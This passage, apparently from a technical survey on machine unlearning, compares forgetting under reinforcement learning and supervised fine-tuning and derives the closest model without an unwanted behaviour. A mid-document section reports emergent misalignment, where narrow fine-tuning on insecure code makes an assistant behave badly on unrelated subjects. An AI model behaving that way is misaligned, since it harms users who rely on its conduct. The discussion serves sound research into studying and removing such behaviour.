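
The experiments used a language model with three billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, trained on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a separate robot-control model trained to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. Dozens of models trained with different settings showed the best trade-offs that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could each achieve between the new task and old abilities. With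 reinforcement learning, old abilities hardly declined as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill only with a much larger loss of old abilities.

To find out why, they trained a small network on pictures of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. The task was small enough to repeat hundreds of times. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so an 8 could be labelled 0 or 4, and many different solutions were equally accurate. In one supervised version, every even digit had the label 0 and every odd digit the label 1, while reinforcement learning could settle on any correct labels. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

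Forward KL from the original, measured on the digits, predicted this loss with an $R^2$ of 0.96, so a single curve accounted for 96% of the variation. The same curve fitted both training methods. The $R^2$ was 0.93 for reverse KL, 0.58 for Fisher-weighted distance and 0.34 for the sum of absolute weight changes. Some models forgot a lot after small weight changes, and others changed their weights a lot without forgetting. In the language models, the $R^2$ for forward KL was 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noisier estimates of both KL and accuracy.

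A correlation alone doesn't show that distance matters more than the training method, so Shenfeld and colleagues worked out an "oracle" distribution of labels, the perfectly accurate one closest in KL to the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from it preserved more accuracy on clothing than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model. The distribution the model ends up with therefore matters more than the algorithm that produced it.

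Their theory explains why reinforcement learning finds nearby solutions without a penalty. It breaks training into two repeated steps:

1. The model writes answers, and only the correct ones count. Among all distributions that contain only correct answers, the resulting distribution is the closest to the current model in reverse KL, because it keeps the correct answers in their existing proportions.
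2. Training moves the model towards that distribution, as nearly as its parameters allow.

Under certain conditions, repeating these steps leads to the perfectly accurate model with the smallest reverse KL from the starting point. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't tend towards that model, because its example answers can come from any source. The theory is best taken as an explanation of a tendency. One of its conditions concerns the shape of the set of distributions that the model can represent, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet it. The theory also concerns reverse KL, while forward KL was a slightly better predictor in the experiment.

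### A different explanation of the same gap

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same difference between the two methods in Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on an arithmetic puzzle raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the puzzle by 25.5 points but lowered its performance on other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points without lowering performance on the other tasks.

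Their explanation concerns the model's distance from the training target, whereas RL's Razor concerns its distance from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a KL that averages over the target's answers, so the model has to spread its probability across all of them. Reinforcement learning minimises a KL that averages over the model's own answers, so the model can concentrate on some good answers and ignore others. Reinforcement learning might therefore seem more likely to abandon old abilities.

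Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves. The target had an "old" peak for existing knowledge and a "new" peak for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, it had to leave the old peak to reach the new one, and reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised learning: overlap with the old peak fell by 0.70, against 0.64. When the model had two peaks, supervised learning caused more forgetting. It took probability from the old peak to cover the new one, reducing the overlap by 0.12, while reinforcement learning moved the model's second peak to the new target and left its first mostly unchanged. Chen and colleagues consider the second simulation more realistic because a real language model has many peaks. In that simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new target was far enough away.

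*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) supports part of this by proving that, in a similar two-part model, the best solution for the reinforcement-learning objective keeps the correct share of probability on the old part.

Under both explanations, it helps to train on answers from the current model, known as on-policy data. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. But they found a weaker link between KL and forgetting (a correlation of only 0.52). For instance, when a small Llama model learned general-knowledge questions, training on another model's answers moved it further in KL than training on its own earlier answers (48.4 against 39.3), but reduced its performance on other tasks less (28.9 points against 34.6).

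Later work has found exceptions to both explanations. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which a model writes its own answers and a better-informed copy of the model supplies a target for every token. After training on four subjects in turn, one version scored 9.9% on tool use, down from 48.9% before any training. On-policy data is therefore not enough to preserve existing abilities. However, this method also caused larger drift in the model's weights and responses, which fits the idea that distance matters.

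Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* that is harder to fit with RL's Razor. They trained the same Qwen model, also on science questions. Their reinforcement-learning model kept more of its old abilities than the supervised one, even though it had a larger KL from the original. It also kept 72.5% of the attention heads that the original used for the task, compared with 59.0% for the supervised model. The result covers one model and one task, and the reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so it is a counterexample to a strict law more than evidence against the general pattern.

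Luo and colleagues object that RL's Razor measures KL on prompts from the new task, while forgetting affects old tasks. They argue that KL on new prompts can substitute for KL on old prompts only when the two kinds of prompts are similar enough. In their experiments, penalising KL on the new task made the model learn less without reliably reducing forgetting.

All these experiments taught models something new, so applying their results to removal is an inference, and some results carry over better than others. A developer could treat "never produce the unwanted output" as the new task and give every other output a reward of 1. The theorem in RL's Razor then describes the closest model that meets the removal condition. The link between KL and forgetting is harder to reuse. The model is supposed to change on prompts from the forget set, and forward KL on those prompts grows without limit as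 the probability of an unwanted output approaches zero, even if nothing else gets worse. A large value there could mean thorough removal or serious damage. KL is much easier to interpret on prompts where the model should stay the same, provided the developer has a good sample of them.

### When a small weight change has broad effects

Fine-tuning often changes only a small part of a model, but it can still affect the model's behaviour more widely. Suppose a model's response to medical questions depends on $w_0+w_1$ and its response to cooking questions on $w_0+w_2$. The aim is to raise the medical response by 1.

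The shortest movement that does this adds 0.5 to both $w_0$ and $w_1$, a straight-line distance of 0.71. It also raises the cooking response by 0.5. The shortest movement that leaves the cooking response unchanged adds 1/3 to $w_0$ and 2/3 to $w_1$, and subtracts 1/3 from $w_2$, a distance of 0.82. The narrow solution is therefore further from the original weights than the broad one, so minimising weight distance gives the broad solution. Penalising changes to the cooking response gives the narrow one.

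Something similar may happen in real models. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning an assistant on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied this effect in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, using rank-1 adapters on nine layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. A rank-1 adapter changes a whole matrix of weights using two lists of numbers. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, the adapter has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million.

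This shows that a very simple change can have broad effects, but a simple change doesn't necessarily keep the weights close to the original. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust emergent misalignment is, follows earlier work in using a single rank-1 adapter with a scaling factor of 256. A multiplier that large can make the adapter's two short lists of numbers move the weights a long way.

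Broad effects are also hard to avoid by adjusting the training schedule. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, none of the 29 schedules tested on one model and one subject improved general behaviour without increasing the loss on the narrow training data. Researchers disagree about whether mixing harmless examples into the training data helps. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of this disagreement to the tests used. On Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, lengthening the test prompts alone substantially changed the amount of misalignment measured on the standard benchmark.

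## The closest model without the behaviour, derived

Once a developer has fixed a removal condition and a measure of deviation, finding the closest model is an optimisation problem. With $q$ for the original model and reverse KL as the deviation, the problem is

$$\min_p\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\quad\text{subject to } p \text{ meeting the removal condition}$$

Here $p$ can be any probability distribution over the outputs, whether or not a real network could represent it. For several useful removal conditions the solution is a short formula.

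### Deleting the unwanted outputs

Let $A$ be the set of unwanted outputs, and suppose the condition is that they never occur, so $p(A)=0$. The obvious candidate is the original with $A$ deleted and everything else scaled up to fill the space:

$$\tilde q(x)=\frac{q(x)}{1-q(A)}\ \text{ outside } A,\qquad \tilde q(x)=0\ \text{ inside } A$$

To check that nothing is closer, take any $p$ that avoids $A$. Outside $A$, $q(x)$ equals $(1-q(A))\,\tilde q(x)$, and substituting this into the definition of KL gives

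$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\tilde q)-\ln(1-q(A))$$

The last term is the same for every $p$ that avoids $A$. The other term is zero when $p=\tilde q$ and positive otherwise. So $\tilde q$ is the closest distribution, and its distance from the original is $-\ln(1-q(A))$. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) derived this rule for language models as a special case of a more general theorem.

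In the earlier example with three outputs, A, B and C had probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Deleting A and rescaling gives (0, 0.625, 0.375), at a distance of $-\ln 0.8\approx0.223$ nats. A model that only ever produces B also avoids A, but its distance is 0.693 nats. The identity splits this into the unavoidable 0.223 and another 0.470 for dropping C. Moving all of A's probability to B gives (0, 0.7, 0.3), at a distance of 0.236 nats. Rescaling gives the smallest distance because it keeps the odds between B and C at 5 to 3.

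The divergence from the original model depends on how often the original produced the unwanted behaviour. If an unrelated prompt leads to it once in a million tries, the divergence is a millionth of a nat. On a prompt that leads to it 99% of the time, the divergence is 4.6 nats, and no method that removes the behaviour can make it smaller. We can also sample from $\tilde q$ without changing the model by running the original repeatedly until it produces an output outside $A$. This filter needs a reliable test for $A$.

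The closest distribution can still be a bad one if $A$ is too narrow. The earlier model recites a ten-digit phone number correctly 35% of the time, with an independent 0.9 chance of getting each digit right. If $A$ contains only the exact number, deletion and rescaling raise the share of answers with exactly one wrong digit from 39% to 59%. These near misses were the most common of the remaining outputs, so they gained the most probability from rescaling. The formula works correctly in this case, but the developer should have put the near misses in $A$ too.

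### Allowing a small probability

For a language model, a cap is a more realistic condition than a ban. If $p(A)$ may be at most $c$, and $c$ is below $q(A)$, the closest distribution scales $A$ down to $c$ and scales everything else up to $1-c$, keeping the proportions inside each group. Its distance from the original is

$$c\ln\frac{c}{q(A)}+(1-c)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-q(A)}$$

Capping A at 0.05 in the example gives (0.05, 0.594, 0.356), which is 0.094 nats from the original model, less than half the distance when A is removed completely. A cap of 0.1 gives about (0.1, 0.563, 0.338), at a distance of 0.037 nats. This is slightly closer than the (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) considered earlier, which was 0.040 nats away.

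Khalifa and colleagues' theorem covers this case as well. They let a developer choose any feature $\phi(x)$ of an output and fix its average, for example that half of all generated texts mention a woman. When a distribution with positive probability everywhere can meet the requirement, the closest one has the form

$$p(x)\propto q(x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$$

where $\propto$ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1". For the cap, $\phi$ is 1 inside $A$ and 0 outside. A cap of 0.05 corresponds to $\lambda\approx-1.56$, which multiplies A's weight by 0.21 before rescaling. As $\lambda$ goes to minus infinity, the cap tightens into the ban.

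### Why forward KL is infinite under a ban

Forward KL averages over the original model's outputs, some of which are in $A$. If the changed model gives those outputs probability zero, the sum contains $q(A)\ln(q(A)/0)$, which is infinite however small $q(A)$ is. Forward KL is therefore infinite for every model that never produces an output in $A$, so it can't rank the rescaled model above one that only produces B.

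With a cap, forward KL is finite again. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits it into one part that compares the total probability of each group of outputs and other parts that compare the proportions within each group. The paper's groups are correct and incorrect answers, but the split works for any two groups. Keeping the original proportions makes the within-group parts zero, so the same distribution is closest under both forward and reverse KL, but its distance from the original differs. In the example, forward KL is 0.14 nats with a cap of 0.05 and 2.26 with a cap of one in a million, while reverse KL never exceeds 0.223.

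### An early use in image generators

*Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs* (Kong and Chaudhuri, 2022) uses deletion and rescaling as a target for image models. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns random noise into pictures, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those pictures from real ones. Training the generator to fool the discriminator makes its pictures realistic. To redact unwanted pictures, Kong and Chaudhuri continue this training but also give the discriminator examples of them labelled as fake, so the generator can no longer fool it with them. They prove that the ideal generator then produces the data distribution with the unwanted set deleted and the rest rescaled. This equals the closest model only if the original had learned the data distribution perfectly, which no real GAN does.

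They tested this by removing one class of picture from each of three small models, which had originally been trained for 200 passes over their data.

| Removed class | Share of outputs before | Share after | Extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten zeros (MNIST) | 11% | 0.005–0.008% | 8 |
| Aeroplanes (CIFAR-10) | 13% | 0.8–1.2% | 30 |
| Aeroplanes (STL-10) | 6.2% | 0.08–0.12% | 40 |

The ranges cover three ways of specifying the unwanted set: a list of examples, a yes-or-no check, and a classifier whose gradients help the training. Image quality on CIFAR-10 did not get worse, with an FID of 36.2 before and 33 to 35 after, although the later comparison set is slightly different because it leaves out aeroplanes.

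Kong and Chaudhuri also retrained CIFAR-10 models after deleting pictures related to the unwanted class. For frogs, the retrained model still drew them 5.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the redacted model. Redaction can also target faults that were never in the data, for which there are no training pictures to delete. For example, the same GAN sometimes drew objects that looked like two things at once. Redaction reduced these only from 2.3% to 1.7% of outputs, but improved the FID from 36.2 to about 27.

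### A retrained model does not rescale

Deleting outputs and rescaling spreads the freed probability over the remaining outputs in proportion to their existing probabilities. A retrained model behaves differently. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) shows this for image classifiers, whose outputs are labels. A classifier that has never seen a car mostly calls cars trucks. On the paper's measure of how often a model treats cars as trucks, retrained models scored 90%, while ten existing unlearning methods scored between 7% and 77%. An observer can use this gap to tell that an unlearned model was once trained on cars.

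Their remedy is to give each remaining label $y$ a score $s_y$ for its similarity to the deleted one, and to fix the average similarity at a higher level. The closest distribution that meets both conditions is again exponential, proportional to $\tilde q(y)\,e^{\beta s_y}$. This method scored 84% on cars. In the three-output example, suppose C resembles A and B doesn't, with scores of 1 and 0 and $\beta=1$. The target becomes (0, 0.38, 0.62), which is 0.346 nats from the original, compared with 0.223 for plain rescaling. So imitating a retrained model here means changing the original more. The extra change is worthwhile if the goal is to hide that the data was ever used, but not if the goal is only to remove the output.

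### When the unwanted behaviour is a distribution

The boundary of $A$ is often hard to define. Nobody has a list of all pictures of horses, but an image model's outputs for the prompt "horse" form a distribution $q_u$, which is high for typical horse pictures and falls gradually as pictures become less typical. Khalafi and colleagues define removal in terms of such a distribution and solve three versions of the problem. For one unwanted distribution, the answers are as follows.

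| Deviation to minimise | Removal condition | Closest distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\parallel q)$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\parallel q_u)\ge b$ | Ratio: $p\propto q^{1+\eta}/q_u^{\,\eta}$ |
| Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\parallel p)$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_u\parallel p)\ge b$ | Difference: $p\propto q-\lambda q_u$ |
| Reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\parallel q)$ | $\mathbb{E}_p[q_u]\le\epsilon$ | Exponential: $p\propto q\,e^{-\lambda q_u}$ |

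The developer chooses the thresholds $b$ and $\epsilon$, which determine $\eta$ and $\lambda$. In the last row, $\mathbb{E}_p[q_u]$ is the average probability (or density) that the unwanted distribution gives to the changed model's outputs. All three proofs use the same method as the proof for the ban. They rewrite the objective as a KL divergence between $p$ and a fixed distribution, plus a constant, so the best $p$ is that fixed distribution.

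The difference formula needs only samples of the unwanted outputs, such as a few memorised photographs, whereas the other two need a model that can evaluate $q_u$. The difference is also connected to retraining. If 25% of the original distribution is forget-set material, subtracting a quarter of $q_u$ and rescaling leaves exactly the distribution of everything else. $\lambda$ must be small enough that no probability becomes negative.

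### Strong duality

A removal condition is awkward to train with, whereas a single number to minimise is easy. The usual trick is to put a price on breaking the condition. The price is called a multiplier, $\lambda$, and the number to minimise becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)+\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_p[q_u]-\epsilon\big)$$

for the condition in the last row of the table. A model that breaks the condition pays a charge, and one that more than meets it gets a rebate. For any price, the lowest achievable total is at most the true cost of the closest permitted model, since that model pays no charge. Strong duality means that at the best price the two are equal. The developer can then solve the original problem by finding the right price.

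This can fail because, as the penalty increases, the model with the lowest total score may jump from one that breaks the condition to one that far exceeds it, skipping the one the developer wants. Such jumps can happen when the permitted models don't form a convex set, meaning that a blend of two permitted models may be forbidden. The condition "stay at least this far from $q_u$" can create such a set. If $q_u$ gives two outputs probability 0.5 each, a model that always produces one of them is 0.69 nats away, whichever output it is. Blending the two such models equally gives $q_u$ itself, at distance zero.

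Khalafi and colleagues prove strong duality despite this. Their proof combines two models by using one model's density on part of the space of outputs and the other's on the rest, rather than blending them everywhere. By a theorem of Lyapunov, the space can be divided so that the deviation, the distance from $q_u$ and the total probability all equal the required averages. The theorem needs outputs that vary continuously, so that no single output has positive probability. That is a fair idealisation of images but not of text, which consists of separate tokens. For text, the ratio and difference formulas are still correct whenever some multiplier makes them meet the threshold exactly, as happens below. The exponential version has a convex set of permitted models, so ordinary theory covers it for both text and images.

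Every threshold has a matching multiplier, so a developer can set either one. Khalafi and colleagues argue that thresholds are better in practice because they have a direct meaning, whereas a developer can't tell from a multiplier of 4.1 how often horses will still appear. Thresholds help more when there are several concepts to remove, because equal multipliers remove the easy ones too much and the hard ones too little.

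### Comparing the formulas

Suppose the unwanted distribution gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, so it overlaps with the outputs worth keeping. The ratio with $\eta=1$ is $q^2/q_u$, which reduces the probability of A to about 0.014. The other formulas in the table use settings that reduce it by the same amount.

| Formula | A | B | C | Reverse KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
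| Cap on A, rest rescaled | 0.014 | 0.616 | 0.370 | 0.168 |
| Difference, $\lambda\approx0.24$ | 0.014 | 0.608 | 0.377 | 0.168 |
| Exponential, $\lambda\approx4.1$ | 0.014 | 0.517 | 0.469 | 0.189 |
| Ratio, $\eta=1$ | 0.014 | 0.474 | 0.512 | 0.210 |

The ratio changes the outputs worth keeping the most, making C more probable than B. Before rescaling, it multiplies each output's original probability by $q/q_u$, which is 6 for C and about 3.3 for B, so C gains a factor of 1.8 over B. That factor would be the same if $q_u$ gave both outputs a hundred times less probability. The exponential depends on the absolute gap between their probabilities under $q_u$, which is 0.10, and C gains a factor of only 1.5. The ratio's advantage is that its result is farther from $q_u$, at 1.68 nats against 1.63 for the exponential. Each formula is the best for its own condition, so the choice depends on whether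 the developer wants distance from $q_u$.

The ratio often shifts the outputs worth keeping as well as removing the unwanted ones. For example, a model's outputs might lie along a line, half in an unwanted bell curve centred at 0 and half in one worth keeping centred at 3, both with standard deviation 1. With $\eta=1$, the ratio puts nearly all the probability around 6, where the original model produced almost nothing, while the exponential leaves the good outputs near 3. Khalafi and colleagues show the same effect in two dimensions, where the ratio pushes the retained clusters away from the deleted one.

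Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, work out the price of this exactly for a related problem: choosing which training data to delete so that what remains is far from an unwanted distribution $p_1$ and close to a retained one $p_2$. They use KL divergences averaged over $p_1$ and $p_2$. For bell curves of equal width, a distance of $\alpha$ from $p_1$ forces a distance from $p_2$ of at least

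$$\Big(\sqrt{\alpha}-\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1\|p_2)}\Big)^2$$

once $\alpha$ exceeds $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1\|p_2)$. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, that divergence is 2 nats. Asking for 2 costs nothing, because $p_2$ itself is far enough away. Asking for 4.5 means moving a full standard deviation beyond $p_2$, at a cost of 0.5. A developer who sets the threshold above the natural separation therefore damages good outputs without making the unwanted ones meaningfully rarer.

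The exponential has a different weakness, which matters most for text. Its exponent contains the probability $q_u(x)$ itself, and a typical long answer may have a probability of $10^{-40}$, so the multiplier must be around $10^{40}$ to have any effect. With that multiplier, an equally harmful answer in unusual words, with a probability of $10^{-42}$, keeps 99% of its weight. A cap on a well-chosen set $A$ avoids this, if someone can define the set.

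### The same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. It usually trains a separate reward model on human preferences, which then scores each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with a reward $r(x,y)$. The language model learns to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original:

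$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Lambert derives the solution step by step. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-r/\beta$. Moving the reward inside the logarithm makes this a KL divergence from

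$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

minus $\ln Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the best model is $\pi^*$.

Removal is thus a special case of RLHF. A reward of −1 for outputs in $A$ and 0 for all others gives the capped distribution. In the three-output example, $\beta\approx0.64$ gives the cap of 0.05, and $\beta=0.1$ reduces A's probability to about one in 88,000. Setting the reward to $-q_u$ gives Khalafi and colleagues' exponential formula. Strong removal is sensitive to scoring errors. At $\beta=0.1$, a harmless answer that a classifier wrongly scores at −0.3 keeps only 5% of its original weight before rescaling.

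### What a network can represent

All these formulas describe ideal distributions, which a trained network may be unable to match. Khalafi and colleagues call the difference the parametrisation gap. It is separate from any failure of duality, so a developer who knows exactly which distribution to aim for may still not reach it.

Language models face this problem because they write one token at a time. Khalifa and colleagues point out that the formula gives the relative probabilities of complete texts but no direct way to generate one. To follow the ideal distribution, the model would have to multiply each token's original probability by the chance that the text will avoid $A$ if that token is chosen. In the phone-number example, the probability that the first digit is correct should fall only from 0.90 to 0.85. After eight correct digits, the ninth should be correct with probability 0.47,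 and after nine, the tenth must be wrong. A network has to learn to look ahead in this way from examples, so Khalifa and colleagues train a second model to approximate the ideal one.

In a simpler case from Kong and Chaudhuri, the original is a standard bell curve, and everything beyond 1.5 on either side is unwanted, which is 13% of outputs. The closest distribution without those outputs is the same curve with its tails cut off. If the model can only represent bell curves, refitting one to the remaining data still leaves about 4% of outputs in the tails. Getting that down to 0.1% requires a much narrower curve, 0.39 nats from the original, whereas an unrestricted distribution could do it at 0.14 nats. The restricted model ends up nearly three times as far away because narrowing the curve also pulls the acceptable outputs toward the centre.

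When a network can't match the target, the training objective determines which errors it makes. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) trains language models towards filtered targets of this kind and finds the same trade-off that separates supervised fine-tuning from reinforcement learning. Minimising a KL divergence averaged over the target's outputs preserves variety but lets some unwanted outputs through. Averaging over the network's own outputs instead keeps the unwanted outputs out but tends to lose some good ones.

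*ThinkSafe* (2026), on training reasoning models with their own safe answers, bounds how often the trained network's answers fail the filter. If the KL from the filtered target to the network, averaged over the target's outputs, is $\delta$, then at least a fraction $e^{-\delta}$ of the network's answers pass. With $\delta=0.05$, up to 4.9% could fail. For the bound to guarantee fewer than one failure in a million, $\delta$ would have to be about a millionth of a nat, which is far too small to check by sampling. The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, but a developer has to measure it directly.

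Khalafi and colleagues expect a small gap when the target is a smooth modification of the original and the unwanted outputs are well separated from the rest. They expect a large one when the two overlap heavily, when the threshold is very strict, or when training can adjust only a small part of the network, as with low-rank adapters. They list several signs of a large gap during training:

- The model keeps breaking the removal condition.
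- The multiplier swings up and down, or climbs to a ceiling and stays there.
- Stricter thresholds stop producing any further removal.
- KL from the original or picture quality gets much worse than the amount of removal would justify.

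## Why simple removal objectives ruin a model

The most direct way to make an output less likely is gradient ascent on the forget set. For prompts $x$ with unwanted answers $y$, this means minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Gradient ascent is meant to reverse the original training, but it starts from the finished parameters. The original training on an example started from earlier parameters, when the model still predicted that example badly. In their survey of unlearning methods, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that gradient ascent takes the model along a new path and leaves much of its internal representation of the forgotten material intact.

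Training a model on a simple removal objective does a lot of damage because the objective has no lower bound, doesn't determine where the removed probability goes, and changes weights that other behaviour also depends on.

### Ten steps of gradient ascent

A network computes a number called a logit for each possible output. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

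$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The slope of $\ln p_A$ is $1-p_A$ with respect to A's logit and $-p_j$ with respect to the logit of any other output $j$. A gradient step of size 1 that lowers $\ln p_A$ therefore subtracts $1-p_A$ from A's logit and adds $p_j$ to the logit of each other output. In the example with outputs A, B and C at probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the first step lowers A's logit by 0.8 and raises B's by 0.5 and C's by 0.3. The table continues from this step. Its last column gives the smallest reverse KL from the original that any distribution with the same probability of A could have.

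| Steps | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Smallest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.625 | 0.307 | 0.073 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.724 | 0.259 | 0.189 | 0.162 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.814 | 0.183 | 0.292 | 0.205 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.948 | 0.052 | 0.515 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.000000005 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.690 | 0.223 |

After two steps, A is nearly gone and the model is still fairly close to the best available solution. After ten steps, C has almost disappeared too, although it was not meant to be removed.

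### Training that never finishes

Ordinary training raises the correct output's logit in proportion to $1-p$, which shrinks to zero as the model learns. Gradient ascent lowers A's logit in proportion to $1-p_A$, so the updates are largest when the model has already stopped producing A. The loss on A rises from 1.6 to 19 in ten steps, then by about 2 with each further step. Training never converges because $\ln p_A$ has no lower bound.

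Zhang and colleagues consider this the main reason for catastrophic collapse. They show that in a simple linear classifier, an example the model has already forgotten still produces a gradient of constant size, so the parameters keep moving away at a constant speed. The developer has to decide when to stop, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in how the right moment varied between tasks in their experiments.

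### Where the removed probability goes

The closest solution keeps the odds between B and C at 5 to 3, or about 1.7. Each step of gradient ascent adds $p_B$ to B's logit and $p_C$ to C's, so the more likely output gains more. The odds rise from 1.7 to 2.0 after one step, 2.8 after two and about 2,300 after ten.

Most of this shift happens after A has lost nearly all its probability. The fourth step takes only 0.3 percentage points from A but moves 7.6 points from C to B. Studies of fine-tuning dynamics call this the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses it one step at a time and notes that the same kind of negative gradient occurs in preference training and reinforcement learning. According to *SPS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, the effect occurs because pushing down a token of negligible probability barely affects that token but increases the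 sum in the softmax's denominator, which shrinks the share of nearly every token except the most likely one.

This matters a great deal if B is a paraphrase of A. In an experiment on TOFU, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* grouped the original model's possible answers by probability and found that the most likely ones were also closest in meaning to the answer the model was supposed to forget. During gradient ascent, these answers first became more probable, then less probable as the model broke down. Stopping early may therefore leave a model that still expresses the same knowledge in different words, but continuing may ruin the model.

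### Weights shared with other behaviour

The three-output example has only one prompt, and each output has its own logit to adjust. A real network computes its logits for all prompts from the same weights. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with log-odds $w\cdot x$, where $x$ is a unit vector that represents the question. Once the model has forgotten the answer to a question $x_f$, each further ascent step on that question subtracts nearly $x_f$ from $w$. This lowers the log-odds for any other question $x_r$ by nearly $x_f\cdot x_r$.

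Suppose this overlap is 0.1 and the model originally answers the other question correctly 99% of the time. After ten steps, it still answers correctly 97% of the time, while the odds of the forgotten answer have fallen by a factor of about 22,000. After 100 steps, it answers correctly less than 0.5% of the time. Because ascent never ends, even a small overlap eventually ruins an unrelated ability.

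*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) used gradients to estimate how much each step of ascent affected a language model's performance on forgotten and retained data. The drop in performance on retained data closely matched the drop on forgotten data in size and timing. The paper attributes the damage mostly to the factor $1/p$ in the slope of $\ln p$, which gives the most weight to tokens to which the model already assigns low probability.

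How much two behaviours interfere depends on the angle between their gradients. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that when the forget and retain gradients are in significant conflict, any sufficiently small update that improves one objective must worsen the other. If the gradients are at right angles, a small step can remove one behaviour without affecting the other. Real models seem to be somewhere in between. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) studied "grokked" models, which are trained long after they fit the data, until they generalise well. It reported a correlation of about 0.45 between forget and retain gradients in these models, and estimated that each example activates about half of the network's modules.

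### When forgotten and retained data are alike

If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a model retrained without it performs about as well on it as on any other unseen data. A retrained classifier that gets 90% of new pictures right will get about 90% of the forgotten ones right. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) prove in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that with $n$ forgotten examples, the chance of these two accuracies differing by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. For 1,000 examples and a gap of five percentage points, that is 1.3%. Gradient ascent pushes the model towards failing on the forget set, and so away from the retrained model.

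They then analyse logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, when the developer raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Consider 900 retained and 100 forgotten examples, and a feature that occurs in 90 of the former and 5 of the latter, always indicating the correct label. Each example with the feature contributes a loss of $e^{-w}$, where $w$ is the feature's weight, and a penalty of $0.005w^2$ keeps the weight small. Averaging the loss over each set gives:

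| Training | Quantity to minimise | Best $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original, on all the data | $0.095e^{-w}+0.005w^2$ | 1.71 |
| Retrained, on the retain set | $0.1e^{-w}+0.005w^2$ | 1.75 |
| Descent on the retain set, ascent on the forget set | $(0.1-0.05)e^{-w}+0.005w^2$ | 1.33 |

Retraining raises the weight slightly, because the feature is a little more common in the remaining data. Ascent lowers it, because the forgotten examples cancel half the evidence from the retained ones. Stopping ascent early limits the harm but is still worse than doing nothing, because the weight moves in the wrong direction from the first step.

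Later training on the retain set can't always repair the damage from ascent. In an example from Mavrothalassitis and colleagues, a small non-linear classifier has to forget two points that lie exactly where two retained points do. Ascent cancels the influence of the retained pair, so the best solution under the combined objective has a different boundary between the classes. It classifies 10 of the 12 retained points correctly, compared with 11 for retraining. This boundary is a local minimum of the retain loss, so further training can leave the model stuck there.

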